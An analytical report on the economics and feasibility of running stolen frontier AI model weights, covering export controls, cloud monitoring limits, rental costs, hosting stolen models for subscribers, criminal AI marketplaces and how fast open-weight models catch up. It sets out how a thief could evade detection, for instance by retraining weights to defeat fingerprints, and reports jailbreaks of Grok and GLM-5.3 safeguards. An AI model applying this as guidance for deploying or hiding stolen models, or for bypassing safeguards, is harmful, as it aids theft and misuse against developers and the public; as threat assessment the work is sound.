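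In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted this kind of remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

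"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B300 does about 13,500 trillion four-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one B300 = 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

accelerators below the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222

One machine with eight B300s uses less than 4% of the limit, and a cluster of 64 B300s uses 29%. A Chinese company could therefore run one copy of a stolen model abroad and stay well below the limit. The rule appears to count all Chinese customers at a data centre together, however, so a site with many of them could still reach it. The rule makes sense as a limit on training and large-scale use, but it does little to stop a recipient who needs only a few machines.

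It also removes the export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

None of this is aimed at criminals. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it hadn't finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later. Providers have their own reasons to check customers, since payments with stolen cards cost them money, but checking payment details won't reveal what a customer intends to run.

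A cloud provider can see who pays, how many machines they use and how much data they move. An upload of more than a terabyte followed by weeks of heavy use is unusual for a small customer, but running K3 legally produces the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the rest probably runs open-weight models, so a thief could hide the use of a stolen model among a good deal of similar activity.

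To tell the difference, a provider would have to look inside the customer's files, and most providers promise not to do that without a reason. A developer that knew about a theft could give providers a digital fingerprint of the stolen checkpoint to search for. But compressing or retraining the weights changes the files, and many recipients would do one or both anyway.

### What companies, criminals and individuals can get

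Companies can get hardware more easily than other potential users of stolen weights, but they also have the most to lose by running a stolen model on it. An order for eight accelerators would not suggest a theft. But a company that rents a large cluster may well be renting from one of the victim's own suppliers. Google and Amazon supply most of Anthropic's computing power, and Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's. Those firms would have strong commercial reasons to help investigate.

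If a company controls its own data centres, no outside provider could notice it running a stolen model. One such company is Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, describes Megaspeed's unclear ownership and possible ties between its owners and China.

An organised criminal group could afford any set-up except the rack. Nevo puts a large cybercrime group's operation at up to $1 million, which would cover a B300 machine and its electricity for a long time. Owning the machine is risky for such a group because it is traceable and hard to move, and police can seize it. Renting one for a week costs about $15,000 at the November rate. A group that needs the model for only one campaign would probably rent.

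An individual with RAND's $10,000 could rent the same machine for about 115 hours and, at 111 tokens per second, generate about 46 million tokens. That is far fewer than the two billion implied by RAND's price, but more than enough for the "dozens of queries" that worry Anthropic. Transferring K3's files over a 1-gigabit line would take 3.5 hours and cost about $300 in rent if the machine sits waiting, which is a noticeable part of a small budget.

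The same person would do much worse at home. The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 256 GB, while the smallest version of K3 that Featherless lists takes up 466 GB. An individual could run that version from the main memory of a large workstation, but slowly and with a clear loss of quality.

The size of a model like K3 keeps most individuals from owning a suitable machine, but not from renting one for a few days. Whether they can rent one depends on how carefully rental companies check their customers.

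### When the thief keeps the files

A thief who runs the model can also let other people use it over the internet. The model's size doesn't matter to those users, who need only a phone or a laptop and don't have to port anything.

The cost per user can be low. At the November rate, a thief could rent one eight-B300 machine for about $63,000 a month. With the cache stored in the usual way, the machine can serve about 30 long conversations at once. If each subscriber is connected a tenth of the time, it could support about 300 subscribers, and each would have to pay roughly $210 a month to cover the rent. A larger cluster with well-tuned software would be much cheaper per user. The thief's service couldn't compete with a legitimate provider on price, but it could sell answers that legitimate providers refuse to give.

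Hosting also suits a thief who wants to keep making money, because the thief can charge users every month and cut off anyone who doesn't pay. If the thief sells the files instead, the first buyer can resell them or post them publicly, and the price then collapses.

Buyers of access can't retrain the model for their own purposes, and the thief can read everything they type and could sell it or hand it to the police. A fraudster might accept that, but an intelligence service wouldn't want thieves reading its questions. States that receive a stolen model would therefore insist on getting the files, or host the model themselves. A state could also let friendly groups use the model without giving them a copy.

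A hosted copy is the easier kind for the developer to deal with. A public service has to advertise, so investigators can find it, subscribe and compare its answers with those of the developer's own model. Its servers can also be seized, and when they go offline every customer loses access at once. These steps are much harder if the servers are in a country that won't cooperate, or if the thief sells only to a few trusted customers.

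### How criminals get models now

Criminals already buy and sell hosted access, mostly to models that belong to legitimate companies. In February 2025, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit described a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members used customers' exposed login details to get into hosted AI services. They altered the services to produce forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities, and resold the access with instructions. Some members built the tools, others supplied them to users, and the users made the images.

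Pillar Security, an Israeli company, reported a similar business in January 2026, which it called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Attackers scanned the internet for poorly protected AI servers, including some running self-hosted open-weight models, and a marketplace resold access to them. This lets a criminal use a self-hosted model without paying for the hardware or setting it up.

Chatbots marketed to criminals usually run on somebody else's model. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two that sellers offered on Telegram under the name WormGPT. One was xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards, and the other was built on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. In February 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI, ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

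None of these reports describes a criminal group running a very large model on machines it had bought or rented. A group that did so quietly would be much harder to find than one selling subscriptions on Telegram, so one could exist without appearing in them. But the seller of Xanthorox didn't provide a self-hosted model, despite evidently thinking that customers would value one.

Criminals may prefer hosted access because large models cost too much for them to run, or simply because it is convenient. A stolen account is nearly free, needs no maintenance and often gives access to a better model than any the criminal could download. The Mixtral case suggests convenience, at least for the buyers. The smaller version of Mixtral fits on a good home computer when compressed, so people who paid to use it on Telegram could have downloaded it and run it at home.

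A stolen frontier model would have to offer such customers something a hacked account doesn't. It could answer without refusing, and its developer couldn't monitor its use or cut off access. All four reports also predate K3's release in July 2026, so they don't show whether criminals would rent a machine to run a model that strong.

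## How soon open models match what was stolen

If the recipient of a stolen model needs two months to get it running, that delay uses up most of a three-month lead over the best downloadable models, but little of a two-year lead.

### Measuring the lag

The simplest measure of an open-weight model's lag, used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is the number of days since a closed model that scored at least as high first went on public sale. The scores come from a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. At release, the largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, K3 was 95, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, and Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, was 175.

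Epoch AI instead averages the lag between open and closed models over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. It then counted back to the last date when the best closed model available was not clearly better than that open model. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

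The "not clearly better" test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as a match if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. The gap averaged 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that the best score on the index has gained since September 2024.

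Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag the best closed models by about 4.4 months, based on the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. With that lag, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on tests their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, by the people who run a private benchmark called WeirdML, measures how long open-weight models took to match scores first reached by closed models on each of 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests.

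Some of the measured gap between open and closed models may not be real. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup at the host lowers the models' scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks, which could make closed models look further ahead than they are.

The lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer than Raschka's three months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Through most of 2025,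 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

These figures all give the age of the abilities that open-weight models have just acquired, but a thief would want to know how long today's best model will stay ahead. Extending a trend line is a poor way to predict that. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis' main index and projected a lag of zero on that date. Raschka's count for the same day, on a different index from the same firm, was 93 days. Dborin wasn't entirely serious, and pointed out that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

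### Comparing the delay with the lead

If a stolen model is six months ahead of open models, a recipient who needs two days to get it running keeps 99% of that lead. One who needs two months keeps 67%, and one who needs eight months keeps none.

Counting time this way understates the loss, because the early months are worth more. On the first day the stolen model is six months ahead of anything public, and near the end it is barely ahead at all. If open-weight models catch up at a steady rate, the advantage over time forms a triangle, and the part that remains after a delay is a smaller triangle of the same shape:

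share of the total advantage left = (1 − delay ÷ lead)²

| Lead at the time of the theft | After 2 days | After 2 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 96% | 11% | none |
| 6 months | 98% | 44% | none |
| 10 months | 99% | 64% | 4% |
| 14 months | 99% | 73% | 18% |

The delays roughly match cases from earlier sections. Volunteers had K3 running in a fork within about two days, a team of ten could do twenty person-months of reverse engineering in two months, and llama.cpp took eight months to officially support DeepSeek's sparse attention.

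The three-month figure is Raschka's for K3.1 Pro, and the ten-month figure is the top of the range for private benchmarks. The last row adds four months to that for a model stolen before its release, which is a guess because outsiders rarely learn how long a developer has had a model. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a checkpoint stolen that early might be unfinished and perform worse than the released version.

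In practice, closed models' lead over open-weight models stays the same until somebody publishes a better open one, then drops all at once. The value of a stolen model can also drop suddenly if the new release has an ability that only closed models had before.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. It also describes GLM-5.3, a model released about five months later that anyone can download, as having strong abilities of the same kind. Somebody who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had about five months to use an ability that no open-weight model could match. During that period, defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in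 critical software. A thief who took two months to start using the stolen model would have lost that time and also had fewer vulnerabilities left to exploit, because defenders would have fixed some of them.

The formula fits less well when a recipient needs an answer only once. Instructions for making a weapon stay useful after a better model comes out, so the theft brings the harm forward by the lead minus the delay. With a six-month lead and a two-month delay, the recipient gets the answer four months before an open-weight model could have given it.

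### What open models take from a thief and what they provide

Good open-weight models make stolen weights less useful, because a group that can rent machines for K3 needs a stolen model only for tasks that K3 fails at.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap. Using developers' list prices, AISI estimated that one of its simulated attacks, at 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro was the weakest of these at the task. Recipients also don't need stolen weights to avoid refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

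But open releases also help recipients of stolen weights run them, because machines and software set up for K3 would suit a similar closed model. Serving is also getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Some of that efficiency gain presumably comes from public software that a thief could use.

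Which effect is larger depends on the recipient. A well-equipped group could already get a stolen model with a familiar architecture running within days or weeks, so better tools would save it little time. But cutting the model's lead over open models from six months to three would halve the time the group has to use it. For this group, open-weight models probably reduce the value of a theft on balance. A small group without engineers might gain more from the tools, because it could not run the model at all without them. Neither case is very reassuring, because open models make a theft matter less only by giving everyone a similar model.

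### Models that fit on a gaming card

People who can't get a server have to wait for a small model to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The small models it compared had at most 33 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated the finding in December without new measurements, so the estimate predates Mythos Preview and every other model from 2026.

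Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. In Epoch's data, the lag for one small model differs by at least six months between two benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has four billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, 11 months after the release of the first closed model to do that well. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored 52%, a score that a closed model had beaten at least 17 months earlier.

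Small models also store fewer facts, which tuning can't fix. Li's line implies that a 30-billion-parameter model would score about 33 points lower on obscure facts than Claude Fable 5 at its estimated size.

### Model size and affordable memory

MIT researcher Neil Thompson describes two possible futures in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. If only big models have advanced abilities, protecting them from theft is crucial. The abilities spread widely, including to cybercriminals, if small models have them too. In the first case, it matters a good deal whether big models are outgrowing the memory that people can afford.

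For open-weight models, they clearly are. The table compares three leading open models with the hardware of their time, with each stored at K3's average of about 4.5 bits per weight. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier.

| | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |
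| Size at 4.5 bits per weight | 39 GB | 228 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Largest gaming card | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Gaming cards needed | 2 | 10 | 49 |
| Machine with eight accelerators | 640 GB (H100) | 640 GB (H100) | 2,300 GB (B300) |
| Share of the machine filled | 6% | 36% | 68% |

In three years, open-weight models grew 40-fold, while memory grew less than fourfold in the data-centre machine and by a third in the gaming card. An enthusiast with two graphics cards could hold the best open-weight model of 2023 in memory, but could not hold K3.

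Closed models may have grown much less, because they were already large. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 is the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, which outsiders put at 1.8 trillion parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, GPT-4 would have needed two of the H100 machines that were standard in 2023. GPT-5.5 would need two B300 machines at Li's central estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, and between one and four across the full range of the estimate. As far as anyone can tell from such uncertain figures, a thief's customers need about as many top-end machines as they would have needed three years ago.

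Both accelerators and ordinary memory have become much more expensive this year, though. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but prices will fall only if supply grows faster than demand from the big developers.

### When Mythos-level models reach laptops

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder combines these trends into a mid-2026 forecast of when an open-weight model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run on laptops costing $1,000 to $5,000, depending on their memory. Pateder assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks, that progress continues, and that laptops don't improve. Pateder expects real-world performance to catch up 6 to 12 months after benchmark scores do.

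The four-month lag agrees with Epoch's average, and GLM-5.3 came close to that lag in hacking. The extra allowance for real-world performance also seems reasonable, given how much worse open-weight models do on private tests. The assumption about laptops is less safe. Pateder calls it conservative because laptops usually get better, but if the memory shortage raises their prices, $1,000 will buy less memory than when Pateder wrote.

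Epoch's estimate for consumer cards implies an earlier date. If small models still trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, one that matches Mythos Preview's benchmark scores should fit on a gaming card by April 2027. Pateder's later date allows for cheaper machines with less memory, and it seems the better guess for work that depends on rare knowledge.

By either date, the size of Mythos Preview would have kept a stolen copy off home computers for longer than it kept similar hacking abilities from people with servers. Those people had to wait only until GLM-5.3 came out in September 2026, while someone with only a laptop may have to wait another year or two.
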